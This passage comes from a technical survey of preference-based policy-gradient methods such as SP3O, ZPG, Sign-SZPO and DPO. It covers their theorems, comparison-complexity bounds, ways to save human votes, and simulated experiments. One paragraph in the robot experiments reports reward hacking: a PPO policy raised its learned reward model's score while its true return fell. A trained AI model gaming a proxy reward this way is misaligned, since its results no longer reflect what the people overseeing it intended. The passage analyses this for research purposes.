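The argument holds only if the segments in a pair are independent, but SP3O can pair two segments from the same trajectory. The earlier segment's actions then affect the later segment's return, so subtracting that return removes some of the credit those actions should receive. With ten trajectories per round, just under a tenth of uniformly drawn pairs come from the same trajectory.

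### The theorem

Why should a gradient computed from segments improve behaviour over the whole task? Assmus and colleagues define a shorter task, the segment problem. It starts wherever the reference policy's segments start, with the weights from step 2, and lasts L steps. The first L − 1 steps pay the usual rewards. The last step pays Q(s, a) under the reference policy, which covers everything from that step onwards. Their theorem states that if π_ref = π_θ, then for any fixed comparison policy π′,

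∇V(π_θ) = 1/(1 − γᴸ) · ∇[V_seg(π_θ) − V_seg(π′)],

where V is the discounted value in the original task and V_seg the value in the segment problem.

The proof has three parts:

1. Because of the payment at the last step, every action has the same Q-value in both problems.
2. Because of the weighted starting states, the policy visits each state with the same discounted frequency in both problems.
3. A policy gradient depends only on these two things and on the total discounted weight of the steps. That total is 1/(1 − γ) in the original problem and (1 − γᴸ)/(1 − γ) in the segment problem, which gives the factor.

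To check this, let the agent from the two-action example repeat its choice forever, with γ = 0.9. Its value is p/(1 − γ), where p is the probability of action A, so the gradient at p = 1/2 is 0.25/0.1 = 2.5. With two-step segments, the gradient of the segment problem is 0.25 × (1 + 0.9) = 0.475. Dividing by 1 − 0.9² = 0.19 gives 2.5.

Assigning credit at the last step also prevents the double counting that results from adding up judged gaps as if they were rewards. Each gap multiplies only the summed scores of the actions in its own segments. Short segments keep the number of terms in each sum small, which removes some of the noise that long episodes cause.

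The theorem concerns the exact gradient. Zhang and Ying prove a convergence rate for ZPG and a bound on the number of votes it needs, but Assmus and colleagues do not prove either for SP3O.

### Fresh votes and older ones

The condition π_ref = π_θ holds only at the first update of a round. Later updates use votes collected under π_ref, even though π_θ has since changed. The weights correct for the change in action probabilities within a segment, but not for the change in starting states. They also don't correct for the future voters had in mind when comparing segments, which was the future under the reference policy.

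The weights also grow quickly with segment length. If each action in a segment has become 2 percent more likely, the segment's weight is 1.1 for five steps and 2.7 for 50. SP3O clips each step's ratio, to between 0.8 and 1.2 in the experiments, but a 50-step segment with every ratio at 1.2 still has a weight of about 9,100.

Han and Hu show that scores no longer average zero after clipping, so terms that depend only on the starting state may not cancel. With weights for each step, subtracting the average clipped score in each state fully corrects this, but subtracting the average return does not. SP3O makes no such correction. For language models, *Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient* (2026) proves that an update on older data can leave the best policy unchanged only if it weights whole trajectories or combines a KL penalty with a particular baseline. Segment weights do not meet the first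 condition, so a round should not run for long on old votes.

### What SP3O assumes about voters

Like ZPG, SP3O needs a link function of known shape, while an error in its steepness changes only the length of the step.

In their language-model experiment, Assmus and colleagues replaced D with +1 or −1. This avoids the inverse link, but the update follows the policy's win rate instead of its value. In the earlier choice between a sure 1 and a gamble that pays 5 with probability 0.25, the gradient of the value at equal probabilities is 0.0625 towards the gamble. With a judge who always picks the higher return, the ±1 version gives 0.125 away from it. The language-model experiment also took the denominators of the ratios from the original base model, although the current policy produced the text, so the ratios restrained the policy rather than correcting for older data.

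The second assumption is that voters add the return they expect afterwards, under the policy shown, to a segment's reward. Regret voters, as described earlier, mislead a robot that always pushes the boxes. Partial-return voters also mislead it. When they compare one-step segments at the junction, they report a gap of 0.4 in favour of the aisle, but the true gap for this robot is −0.1, so the update has the wrong sign.

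### Putting the votes straight into the loss

Another family of methods uses the same difference of scores but never calculates a return gap. Khorasani, Salehkaleybar and colleagues (2025), in *Fusing Rewards and Preferences in Reinforcement Learning*, introduce the Dual-Feedback Actor. When people prefer action a⁺ to a⁻ in state s, it minimises

−log σ(α[log π_θ(a⁺|s) − log π_θ(a⁻|s)]),

where σ is the logistic function and α is a constant. The policy's own probabilities serve as the prediction of the vote. Apart from the missing reference policy, this is DPO's loss.

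The gradient is a positive weight times the difference between the two actions' scores. *Agentic Multi-Turn Reasoning* (2026) proves a similar result for DPO and a version of GRPO, a common method for training reasoning models. Their gradients sum the same score differences and differ only in the positive weights. But these weights determine where training stops. Suppose A is better than B by 1, so that 73 percent of voters prefer A. The table shows how strongly each method pushes the policy towards A.

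| Current probability of A | Pairwise policy gradient | Fitting the votes, α = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | +0.25 | +0.23 |
| 0.73 | +0.20 | 0 |
| 0.90 | +0.09 | −0.17 |

The policy gradient keeps increasing the probability of the better action. Vote fitting stops when the policy chooses A as often as the voters do, and reverses beyond that point. With α = 0.1, it would stop when the policy chooses A 99.995 percent of the time.

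Khorasani and colleagues prove that this stopping point can be a sensible one. If votes follow the Bradley–Terry model on Q\*, the action values under the best policy for reward plus a bonus for randomness, then the loss has a single minimum:

π(a|s) ∝ exp((β/α) · Q\*(s, a)),

where β is the voters' sharpness. This is also the target of soft actor-critic, a widely used reward-based method. The proof assumes a separate probability for every action in every state and comparisons spread evenly over all pairs of actions. It also needs voters who know how the best policy would continue, which SP3O does not.

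The "fusing" happens when numerical rewards are available. The agent learns Q-values from these rewards and uses them to make its own votes. It takes a recorded state, finds the most similar other state in its memory, and marks whichever of the two recorded actions has the higher Q-value as preferred. In six simulated control tasks, this matched or beat soft actor-critic. The theorem does not cover these artificial votes because they contain no noise, and a consistent label pushes the two probabilities apart without limit.

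There is also a version for whole trajectories. Its proof assumes that the policy can give any trajectory any probability, which is impossible when chance affects the transitions. This version therefore credits actions for results that were due to luck, as DPO does.

*PAWS* (2026) uses only recorded segments. It gives more weight to segments with a higher advantage, keeps the result close to the recorded data, and fits the policy to the weighted segments. This suits cases where new trial runs are too dangerous, but it provides no information about behaviour missing from the records.

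The technical report on Cohere's commercial language model, *Command A* (2025), also describes a loss based on the pair formula. This loss is equivalent to the leave-one-out method when the responses are sampled from the current policy. The rewards come from a reward model or an automatic check.

| Method | Source of the gap | Does it estimate a value difference? |
|---|---|---|
| P3O | Reward model | Yes, as the reward model measures value |
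| SP3O | Log-odds of votes | Yes, between the new and the previous policy |
| SP3O with ±1 | Which segment won | No, it follows the win rate |
| DPO | None | No, it fits the votes |
| Dual-Feedback Actor | None | No, it fits the votes |

### When to use which

The pairwise gradient is the natural choice when the link function is roughly known and the policy is a large neural network that picks actions at random with known probabilities. Language models and most policies for simulated robots are networks of this kind.

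Only perturbation works when the score does not exist. A warehouse controller may follow fixed rules with five adjustable thresholds, such as the battery level at which to recharge. It always acts the same way in the same state, so there is no log-probability to differentiate, but we can still shift the thresholds and compare the results. The same applies if the software does not expose its action probabilities. For very large models, perturbation can also save the memory needed to compute derivatives.

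With few parameters and long episodes, perturbation may be better even when both methods are possible. *Contrasting Exploration in Parameter and Action Space* (Vemula, Sun and Bagnell, 2019) compares the two kinds of search for agents that observe numerical returns. Its upper bounds on the number of samples needed to bring the squared gradient below ε are on the order of d²/ε³ for perturbing parameters and p²H⁴/ε⁴ for varying actions, where p is the number of action dimensions. Ignoring constants, perturbation has the smaller bound when d is below pH²/√ε, which is about 1,300 parameters for one action dimension, 20 steps and ε = 0.1. This crossover is only a rough guide because it comes from upper bounds. Cutting episodes into segments should shift it in favour of the pairwise gradient.

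An unknown link function is a weaker reason to use perturbations. Zhang and Ying prove that Sign-SZPO converges when the link function is unknown, and SP3O has no such proof. But skewed returns can make both a majority vote and the ±1 signal misleading.

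## How many comparisons are needed, and how to need fewer

The vote totals for ZPG and Sign-SZPO are upper bounds from particular proofs. Researchers in optimization study a more general version of the problem, in which they look for the best setting of d numbers but can only ask which of two settings is better. Their results separate the comparisons that no method can avoid from those that depend on how we run the policies and collect the votes.

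### Duels between neighbours

In *Interactively Optimizing Information Retrieval Systems as a Dueling Bandits Problem*, Yue and Joachims (2009) used an algorithm called dueling bandit gradient descent to tune a search engine from its users' choices. The algorithm picks a random direction and compares the current settings with settings a short distance along it. It moves in that direction if the new settings win and stays where it is if they lose. Sign-SZPO moves backwards after a loss, which doubles both the average step and the average squared length of a step. Progress depends on the square of the average step divided by the average squared length, so moving backwards roughly halves the number of comparisons needed.

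The proof assumes a strictly concave value function, which has a single peak, and a smooth symmetric link function. It bounds the regret, which measures how strongly users would prefer the best settings to the two they were shown. After T comparisons, the average regret is at most about

2√(26RdL) / T^(1/4),

where R is the radius of the region of allowed settings and L limits how quickly preference probabilities change. Halving the bound takes 16 times as many comparisons. With d = 100 and R = L = 1, it drops below 1, the largest possible regret, only after about 100 million comparisons. Simulations with 50 parameters went better than that. At the best perturbation distance, average regret ranged from 0.30 to 0.76 across five problems, against about 1 for random settings.

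A policy's value is rarely concave in its parameters, as the warehouse robot's flat region around θ = (−6, −4) shows.

### Why a vote costs more than a value

Jamieson, Nowak and Recht (2012), in *Query Complexity of Derivative-Free Optimization*, found that seeing votes instead of numbers can add very little to the number of queries needed. They studied strongly convex functions, which curve upwards by at least a fixed amount in every direction. With T noisy function values, no method can guarantee an error below the order of √(d/T), while noisy gradients allow an error of order 1/T. For d = 100 and an error of 0.01, that is about a million function values against 100 gradients, ignoring constants. Their algorithm uses only comparisons and converges at the same rate as methods that see noisy values.

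Chayti and colleagues seem to contradict this, because their analysis requires about d/κ² times as many comparisons as noisy values, where d is the number of parameters and κ is the largest gap measured in units of the voters' noise. With 100 parameters and κ = 1, that is a factor of 100. The results differ because they compare votes with different benchmarks. In Chayti and colleagues' benchmark, both function values contain the same random disturbance, which largely cancels when one is subtracted from the other. What remains is small, because a random direction in many dimensions is almost at right angles to the gradient. Vote noise does not shrink in this way, because a vote on two nearly equal options is as noisy as a coin toss whatever the direction.

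Chayti and colleagues also prove that the number of comparisons must grow at least as fast as d² in high dimensions when vote noise dominates, even if the function is smooth and convex and the link is known.

### What the newer results assume

In their November 2026 paper on first-order information, Chen and colleagues estimate the "comparison gradient" without assuming that the link function is known. This gradient is the rate at which the vote share moves away from one half as the parameters change. It equals the ordinary gradient times the link's slope at zero, so it points in the same direction as the ordinary gradient even if the slope is unknown.

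Their estimator uses one vote per random direction v and averages (d/2μ) · (±v) over T votes. Its squared error has two parts:

1. Curvature causes a bias of order μ, so μ must be of order ε if the error is to stay below ε.
2. Each vote contributes a variance of at most d²/(4μ²), so T = d²/(2μ²ε²) votes are enough to keep the random part small.

Together these give d²/ε⁴ votes. If the curvature changes gradually, the bias is of order μ², so d²/ε³ votes are enough. For d = 100, ε = 0.1 and μ = 0.1, the formula in the second step gives 50 million votes for one gradient estimate, or 5 million if μ can be raised to 0.32.

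Chen and colleagues prove lower bounds of the same order that hold even when the link function σ is known. Knowing σ therefore cannot change how the number of comparisons needed for a small gradient error grows with d and ε. In reinforcement learning, it helps instead with weighting large return gaps correctly.

Reaching a nearly stationary point takes on the order of d²/ε⁶ comparisons, or d²/ε⁵ in the smoother case. As an example, consider a task like the earlier grid, where d = 100, the possible gain in value is 20, the target gradient has length 1, the link is logistic, and gradients change by at most 1 per unit of distance. If μ = 0.1 keeps the bias small enough, the full bound is about 10¹⁰ comparisons, whereas ZPG's formula gave 8 × 10¹⁹.

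The bound applies to random outcomes only if both settings use the same random draw, such as the same prompt or the same weather, and the outcome for each draw changes smoothly with the parameters. The warehouse robot fails the second condition because, with its random numbers fixed, its return stays constant as θ changes until the robot suddenly switches to another route. A controller with continuous actions in a smooth simulator might meet this condition.

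*Preference-based optimization from noisy pairwise comparisons* (Wang, Wang and Johanssson, 2025) proves a weaker result for the case where each setting gets its own draw and the judge always picks the better outcome. The bound on the average gradient falls as 1/√T, down to a floor that more comparisons do not lower. One part of the floor comes from the spread of the returns and the other from the spread of the gradients between draws. In the proof, the first part arises only because the draws are separate, so sharing them would remove it.

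The other part can be a real obstacle for sharp judges. Chen and colleagues give an example with two equally likely kinds of day. In one task, a small change in a parameter raises the return at rate 3 on the first kind of day and lowers it at rate 1 on the second. In another task, the change raises the return at rate 1 on the first kind and lowers it at rate 3 on the second. The change helps on average in the first task and hurts in the second, but a judge who never errs casts the same votes in both. The votes differ between the tasks if judges are less consistent when the gap in return is small.

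*Online Convex Optimization with Dueling Feedback* (Lu, Jadav and colleagues, 2026) allows the loss to change after every comparison, even adversarially. The method requires knowing only the link function's slope at zero, but the losses must be convex. Cutting average regret tenfold takes 10,000 times as many comparisons in general, 1,000 times as many if the losses are either smooth or strongly convex, and 100 times if they are both.

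| Result | Assumption about votes | Objective | Rate, without constants | Random returns? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yue and Joachims | Smooth symmetric link | Concave | Average regret √d/T^(1/4) | No |
| Jamieson and colleagues | Right more often than wrong | Strongly convex | Error at least √(d/T) | No |
| Wang and colleagues | Higher return always wins | Smooth | Gradient 1/√T plus a floor | Yes, separate draws |
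| Lu and colleagues | Known slope at zero | Convex | Average regret T^(−1/4) to T^(−1/2) | Loss may change between comparisons |
| Chayti and colleagues | Known link | Lipschitz, may have kinks | d²/(δε³) comparisons | No |
| Chen and colleagues | Unknown smooth link | Smooth | d²/ε⁶ or d²/ε⁵ comparisons | Yes, shared draws |

In Chayti and colleagues' row, δ is the radius of a small neighbourhood, and ε bounds the length of some average of the gradients within it. The definition uses an average because the gradient may not exist at a kink.

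### A "comparison" that nobody makes

Some papers on language models use the same vocabulary for something different. *ComPO* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) starts from pairs of responses that people have already judged. It perturbs the model's parameters and calculates whether the altered model gives the preferred response a higher probability and the rejected response a lower one. If both are true, the altered model wins the comparison. Nobody reads the altered model's output, so even a million such comparisons would require computing time but no new human votes.

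ComPO is thus closer to DPO than to ZPG. It is meant for pairs whose two responses have similar probabilities, on which DPO can make even the preferred response less likely. Its convergence theorem makes the strong assumption that some hidden objective improves exactly when the altered model wins. Suppose model B makes both responses more likely than model A does. Neither model wins, so the objective must have the same value for A and B. But a third model, C, can beat A and tie with B. The objective would then have to be better for C than for A but the same for C and B, so no such objective exists.

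*A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) adds text generated by the current model, but only to measure the KL divergence from a reference model. The comparisons still come from the stored pairs.

### Giving both policies the same luck

In a simulator, the cheapest way to save votes is often to run both policies from the same starting state with the same random numbers. The variance of a return gap is

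Var(r₁ − r₀) = Var(r₁) + Var(r₀) − 2 Cov(r₁, r₀).

In the earlier perturbation example, the runs were independent, so their covariance was zero. The variance was therefore 8, which required 80,000 pairs. With a correlation of 0.9, the variance is 0.8 and 8,000 pairs are enough.

We can calculate the effect exactly for the warehouse robot and its altered copy. Suppose both runs share three random numbers, where the first determines the route, the second whether the aisle is blocked, and the third whether the robot waits or pushes. The variance of the gap then falls from 0.175 to 0.027, and the average gap stays at 0.030.

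This saves few votes on its own, because the voters are as noisy as before. But 90 percent of the pairs now consist of two identical trajectories, so the agent can record a gap of zero for them without asking anyone. The table shows what is needed to reduce the standard error to 0.030, with ten votes on every pair that people see.

| How the agent pairs the runs | Variance from luck | Variance from votes | Pairs | Votes |
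|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent runs | 0.175 | 0.42 | 650 | 6,500 |
| Same random numbers | 0.027 | 0.40 | 470 | 4,700 |
| Same random numbers, identical pairs skipped | 0.027 | 0.04 | 77 | 76 |

Skipping identical pairs also helps with independent runs, since the two runs coincide in a third of pairs, but this method still needs about 3,500 votes. In a task with continuous movements, two runs are almost never identical, so most of the saving in the last row disappears. Shared random numbers also lose their effect in long episodes once the two runs reach different situations. On a physical robot, the two runs can share at most the starting state.

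### Keeping the votes close

Under the logistic link, very small and very large gaps both take many votes to measure. The table gives the number of votes needed to measure a single gap with a standard error of 10 percent of its size.

| True gap | Share of votes for the better run | Votes needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 52.5% | 40,100 |
| 0.5 | 62.2% | 1,700 |
| 1.5 | 81.8% | 300 |
| 3 | 95.3% | 250 |
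| 5 | 99.3% | 600 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 22,000 |

Chayti and colleagues find that their own estimator needs the fewest comparisons when the largest gap is about 1.5. Shared random numbers and shorter segments shrink the gaps caused by chance, but a smaller μ does not.

Discarding lopsided pairs after collecting them can bias the estimate. In the earlier two-step problem, it would remove the gamble's rare wins and leave its frequent losses.

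### Choosing which pairs to show

The same danger arises when an agent picks pairs before anyone votes. *Policy Learning via Active Preference Collection with Applications to AI Prompt Routing* (Roy, Ren and Yu, 2026) learns from a limited number of votes which of several language models is best for each kind of prompt. In each round, the method favours pairs of models whose comparison is still uncertain and informative. In simulations and on three benchmark datasets, it found the best models with significantly fewer votes than uniform sampling.

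Their candidates stay fixed, so every vote adds information about them. A perturbed policy exists for only one update, which leaves little time to learn which comparisons are uncertain. The agent can still choose which of its latest runs to compare, provided that it corrects for the choice. If it shows a pair with probability 1/4, it must multiply the resulting gap by four. Without this correction, the average measures the gap in the chosen pairs instead of the gap between the policies.

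Dividing the votes unevenly among pairs helps much less. The best division gives each pair votes in proportion to 1/√(p(1 − p)), so lopsided pairs get more. For the four pairs in the earlier example (73, 40, 60 and 88 percent), this lowers the variance due to votes by only 3 percent.

### Ranking several candidates at once

A person who has watched four runs can rank them instead of judging two separate pairs. There are 24 possible rankings, so one ranking can provide up to 4.6 bits of information, compared with at most 2 bits from two pairwise judgments.

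Pan, Xia and Chan (2026), in *When Do Rankings Beat Signs?*, work out when the extra information helps to find the gradient's direction. Suppose we move the parameters forwards and backwards along two directions, x₁ and x₂, and rank the four altered policies. From best to worst, the order is forwards along x₂, forwards along x₁, backwards along x₁, backwards along x₂. The value evidently rises along both directions. The ranking also shows, as two separate votes could not, that the slope along x₂ is at least as steep as the slope along x₁. Quadratic curvature has the same effect at both ends of a line, so if it had lifted the forwards policy along x₂ into first place, it would also have lifted the backwards one, which came last.

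Let ε be the allowed angular error in the direction, in radians. If all queries go out in one round, separate votes need on the order of d/ε policies, while rankings need about d + √(d/ε), ignoring logarithms. In an example from Pan and colleagues, with d = 10,000 and ε = 0.0001, rankings reduce the number of policies from 100 million to 20,000. This reduction requires curvature to be nearly equal in all directions, relative to the slope. If curvature can be arbitrarily strong, rankings lose this advantage, and only asking in several rounds reduces the number of policies needed. For d = 100 and ε = 0.01, that number is on the order of 9,900 in one round, 1,800 in two, and 460 with many.

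These counts assume a fixed function and exact rankings, although one extension allows small bounded errors. People would judge each policy from a run or a batch of runs, so luck and voter noise would both disturb the order. Pan and colleagues simulated exact rankings on two small regression tasks, with 6 and 9 parameters, and allowed 16 rounds. Using orderings across pairs left gaps to the best objective value that were 17.5 and 41.7 percent of those left by within-pair votes. With unlimited rounds, other methods did better. Rankings are therefore most attractive when each round is slow, as it is when people have to watch the runs.

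### Momentum and fewer parameters

Momentum combines the current update with earlier ones, giving older updates less weight. If each update counts 0.9 times as much as the one after it, the resulting average is about as steady as a plain average of 19 independent estimates. For a policy with 100 parameters, a single correct sign gives a direction whose cosine with the gradient is typically about 0.08. Averaging 19 such directions raises the cosine to about 0.33.

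But many small updates without momentum also add up to an average, as in the earlier example with 80,000 single-pair updates. Momentum mainly allows larger steps, and it uses information that is several updates old. There is also no good evidence that it reduces the number of votes needed. Pan and colleagues added momentum to every method in one of their comparisons, and Zhang and Ying's robot simulations used AdamW throughout, so neither isolates its effect.

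Reducing the number of parameters has a much larger effect in theory. If the number of comparisons needed grows as d², perturbing a fixed set of 60 parameters instead of 6,000 reduces it by a factor of 10,000, but the policy can then improve only in ways that those 60 parameters allow. Perturbing a different random block in each update, as ZBCPG does, still allows all the parameters to change over time but does not reduce d in this way. ComPO's practical version perturbs only the model's output layer.

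Another option is to search all the parameters and assume that only a few matter. ComPO's theorem assumes a nearly sparse gradient, in which about s of the d entries account for most of the length. Estimating the gradient's direction then takes on the order of s·log(2d/s) comparisons, or about 1,000 with a million parameters and s = 100. The theorem also assumes that the comparisons have no random errors. Nobody can use votes to check whether a policy's gradient is sparse before estimating the gradient.

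### Stored votes and AI judges

Ren and Xie (2026) study learning from previously collected feedback alone in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* They fit a reward model to n stored trajectories and choose a policy cautiously where data are scarce. With numerical labels for whole trajectories, the chosen policy falls short of the best one by at most about H²√(C/n), where H is the number of steps in a trajectory and C measures how rarely the stored data contain what the best policy does. With preference votes, the bound depends on H, C and n in the same way but has extra constants for the preference model. Ignoring constants and logarithms, guaranteeing a shortfall of at most 1 when H = 20 and C = 2 takes 320,000 trajectories.

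The count does not grow as a power of d, and the guarantee concerns the best policy in the class instead of a stationary one. But the method needs a reward model that can represent the true step rewards, stored data that cover good behaviour, and a return that is the sum of the step rewards. If a trajectory succeeds only when every step succeeds, Ren and Xie show that the number of trajectories may have to grow as 2^H, where H is the number of steps. For 20 steps, 2^H is about a million.

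AI judges could supply fresh votes instead. Chen and colleagues note that language models can now imitate human comparisons at much lower cost. More votes reduce random error, but they don't remove the judge's systematic disagreements with people. In local comparisons, even a slight bias toward longer answers can outweigh the true difference, and this can happen even if the judge usually agrees with people on clearly different answers.

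An AI judge that always gives the same answer to the same question shares the drawbacks of the perfectly sharp judge. If the model reports a probability for each answer, one call can replace a panel, but only if those probabilities are a known function of the return gap. Presenting each pair in both orders and averaging the two probabilities helps remove a preference for the run shown first.

A small number of human votes can correct either an AI judge or an old reward model. The judge or model predicts the gap for a very large number of pairs, and people vote on a random sample of them. The estimate is the average predicted gap over all the pairs, plus the average of the human gap minus the predicted gap over the sample. This estimate is right on average even if the predictions are bad, as long as the human gaps are unbiased.

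The saving depends on how closely the predictions match human judgement. In the four-pair example with ten votes per pair, the variance per pair is 1.53, of which 0.96 comes from differences between pairs and 0.57 from votes. If the predictions explain all but 0.10 of the 0.96, the total falls to 0.67, and the same precision takes 56 percent fewer human votes. If the predictions are unrelated to human judgement, the correction adds noise and the agent does better without them.

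## What the experiments show

In the grid and robot experiments on these algorithms, a program generated all the votes, so the results provide no evidence about how people vote. The program calculated the true return of each record, applied a link function to the difference in returns, and drew votes at random with the resulting probability. The experiments show how well the algorithms learn when voters behave as the theory assumes, or when only the link function is wrong.

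### ZPG on a windy grid

Zhang and Ying tested ZPG and its block version, ZBCPG, on a grid of 25 cells. About half the cells have a reward, which is drawn from a standard normal distribution and can be negative. The agent starts in the centre and takes 20 steps, but each step goes opposite to the chosen direction with probability 0.4. An agent that always tries to go up therefore moves up only 0.2 cells per step on average.

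Each algorithm made 1,000 updates, with 1,000 pairs per update and 1,000 votes per pair, for a total of a billion votes. With a real panel of 1,000 people, each person would have to judge a million pairs, which would take about 2,800 hours at ten seconds a pair. The table gives the average return of the final policies, with margins of about ±0.09.

| Link function and panel | ZPG | ZBCPG | Reward model with PPO | Online DPO | DPO |
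|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry, 1,000 people | 1.94 | 1.91 | 1.80 | 1.71 | −4.13 |
| Weibull, 1,000 people | 2.13 | 1.90 | 1.72 | 1.69 | −4.25 |
| Weibull, small panel | 2.02 | 2.16 | 1.63 | 1.69 | −4.22 |

The size of the small panel is uncertain, because Zhang and Ying give 100 in the text and 200 in a figure caption. In the Weibull rows, ZPG and ZBCPG used the correct inverse link, while the other methods assumed Bradley–Terry. The results in those rows therefore reflect both knowledge of the link function and the algorithm itself.

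ZPG and ZBCPG beat the reward model in all three rows, but the lead in the first row is small. The margins come from evaluating the final policies many times, and the paper mentions no repeated training runs. ZBCPG's return rose from 1.90 to 2.16 when the panel shrank, which suggests that training runs can differ by more than the 0.14 gap between ZPG and the reward model in the first row.

By Zhang and Ying's figures, the reward model received votes on 500,000 pairs, half as many as ZPG, although they say they gave every method the same number of votes. All these pairs came from the random starting policy, and the reward model got no new votes during training.

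Even so, a lack of votes probably doesn't explain its lower return in the first row. The reward model was a table with at most 100 entries, fitted to 500 million votes from the correct link function. A random policy on such a small grid reaches every cell, so the votes are enough to estimate the rewards very accurately. The shortfall more likely comes from how the table was fitted or how the policy was trained, for example from PPO's KL penalty.

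DPO's result also calls for caution, because the training itself may have failed. Zhang and Ying attribute the return of −4.13 to the random transitions and a fixed, poor reference policy. But online DPO reaches 1.71 on the same grid with the same loss, using the current policy as the reference instead. The KL penalty was also weak. At its weight of 0.1, each extra unit of reward in DPO's formula makes a response e¹⁰, or about 22,000, times as likely relative to the reference. A penalty this weak should allow a much better policy than the one DPO learned.

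### Splitting the panel

Zhang and Ying also ran ZBCPG with parallel workers that split the panel of voters. Each worker collected 1,000 pairs, with 200 voters when there were five blocks of parameters and 40 when there were 25. More blocks made learning faster but led to a worse final policy.

Zhang and Ying attribute the worse policy to the larger bias from small panels. This is plausible for 40 voters, but the small Weibull panel did not visibly worsen the policy. Using parallel workers also changes the size and noise of each combined update, and the experiment does not separate these effects from the bias. Adding half a vote to each side would be an easy way to test the bias explanation.

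### Two simulated robots

The main test of Sign-SZPO used far fewer votes. Zhang and Ying trained the two-legged runner HalfCheetah and the one-legged robot Hopper for 1,000 updates each. For every update, 101 simulated judges compared one pair of 1,000-step runs. Each judge therefore made 1,000 comparisons per robot, a number real people could manage.

Every method started from a network that imitated 30 runs by an expert that had learned from the true reward. The votes therefore only had to improve a policy that already had some skill at the task.

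The simulated judges were not very accurate. Under the logistic link, when two runs differed in return by 100, the better run received on average 57 percent of the votes in HalfCheetah and 52.5 percent in Hopper. With that gap, a majority vote of 101 judges was right about 93 percent of the time in HalfCheetah and 69 percent in Hopper.

The table gives the mean return and confidence interval of the final policies over 50 random seeds. The evolution strategy keeps whichever policy the judges prefer, without estimating a gradient.

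| Method | HalfCheetah, logistic | HalfCheetah, linear | Hopper, logistic | Hopper, linear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sign-SZPO | 1,589 ± 96 | 1,542 ± 107 | 3,055 ± 90 | 3,006 ± 94 |
| ZPG | 1,734 ± 73 | 1,346 ± 44 | 3,079 ± 86 | 2,831 ± 101 |
| Evolution strategy | 169 ± 36 | 224 ± 40 | 1,858 ± 131 | 1,443 ± 115 |
| Online DPO | 537 ± 45 | 305 ± 51 | 1,250 ± 46 | 1,213 ± 35 |
| Reward model with PPO | 9 ± 78 | −37 ± 57 | 195 ± 27 | 195 ± 26 |

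The two perturbation methods beat all the others by a wide margin, and with 50 seeds this is unlikely to be due to chance. These results are the best evidence that either method works with a realistic number of votes. ZPG did slightly better on HalfCheetah when its assumed logistic link was correct, and the two did equally well on Hopper.

The policy trained with the reward model ended up worse than the one it started from. The return predicted by the reward model kept rising while the true return fell, which is reward hacking. Zhang and Ying trained the reward model on half of the total number of trajectories, or about 500 pairs, all from before policy training began, and never added votes on the behaviour that PPO later produced. The result illustrates the danger of a fixed reward model trained on little data, but someone who noticed the true return falling would stop or collect new votes.

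Better training can improve such baselines. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) compares versions of PPO on a summarisation task, with a separate reward model as the judge. Plain PPO beat the reference summaries 59.6 percent of the time. A version with a new KL term reached 67.5 percent, and the full method, which also retrains the reward model every 100,000 training samples, reached 71.7 percent.

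### Why the wrong link hurts ZPG more

When the votes came from a linear link, ZPG's mean return fell by 388 on HalfCheetah and 248 on Hopper. Sign-SZPO's fell by 47 and 49, within the margin of error. The experiments used one pair per update and symmetric links, so the two methods differed only in step length.

For example, under the linear link used for HalfCheetah, a gap of 100 produces a vote share of 55 percent and a gap of 900 produces 95 percent. ZPG estimates the gaps as the log-odds of these shares, which are 0.20 and 2.94. The second estimate is 14.7 times the first, although the true gap is nine times as large. Above a gap of 1,000, the judges are unanimous and the estimate depends only on the trim.

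Some of ZPG's steps are therefore too long and others too short, which can cause overshooting and unstable training, as Zhang and Ying point out. ZPG still learns because its step directions are as good as Sign-SZPO's. AdamW, the optimiser in these tests, also rescales updates by their recent size, so an error that scaled every value gap by the same factor would largely cancel out.

The linear votes were also somewhat less informative. For small gaps, the vote share rose with the gap only two-thirds as fast as under the logistic link for HalfCheetah, and four-fifths as fast for Hopper. Sign-SZPO used the same noisier votes and its performance fell only a little, so noise alone is unlikely to explain the drop in ZPG's performance.

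### CartPole and a second grid

Zhang and Ying also trained a policy to balance a pole on a cart, a task with two discrete actions. Again, most methods did worse with linear votes, while Sign-SZPO performed about the same. They then tested 1, 4, 16 and 64 pairs per update (N). Over 200 updates, the policy improved much faster with larger N.

That comparison gives each setting the same number of updates, not the same number of votes. Over 200 updates, the agent used 12,800 pairs with N = 64 but only 200 with N = 1. The experiment confirms that more pairs make each sign more reliable, but it does not show whether 64 pairs are better used on one update or on 64 different directions.

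The second grid experiment was meant to test the effect of a wrong link function in a random environment. The agent takes ten steps, and at each step, with probability 1/2, the environment replaces the agent's action with one drawn from a distribution specific to the cell. Each update used 1,000 trajectories and 100 judges. With logistic votes, Sign-SZPO nearly matched the best of the other methods. With linear votes, ZPG reached a final return similar to Sign-SZPO's, but more slowly, and the reward model and both versions of DPO did worse.

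The shape of the link function can hardly explain these losses, although Zhang and Ying attribute them to the wrong link function. The linear link was p = 0.5 + 0.02x, where x is the return gap. For gaps up to 5, the log-odds of p stay within 2 percent of 0.08x, so a method that assumes a logistic link has nearly the right shape and is wrong only about the scale.

Switching from the logistic link to the linear one mainly makes the votes noisier. A gap of 1 gives a vote share of 73 percent under the logistic link but only 52 percent under the linear one. If the KL weight stays the same, the penalty becomes 12.5 times as strong relative to the estimated reward, which would hold back the reward model and DPO. A fair test of the link's shape would match the slopes at zero and retune the KL weight.

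### SP3O and longer tasks

Assmus and colleagues compared SP3O with ZPG, P3O and online DPO on three simulated robots: Ant, HalfCheetah and Swimmer. They started from random policies and made 100 updates, each with ten trajectories and 50 simulated votes per pair. They ran each experiment with 100 seeds and varied the task length. The results for reward per step were as follows.

| Method | Ant, longer tasks | HalfCheetah, longer tasks | Swimmer, longer tasks |
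|---|---|---|---|
| SP3O | Improves | Stays level | Improves |
| P3O | Stays level | Stays level | Gets worse |
| Online DPO | Improves | Gets worse | Gets worse |
| ZPG | Gets worse | Gets worse | Gets worse |

For the longest tasks, SP3O beat the other methods on all three robots with at least one of the segment lengths 5, 20 and 50. The other methods did not have several segment lengths to choose from. The experiments also did not compare SP3O with a reward model.

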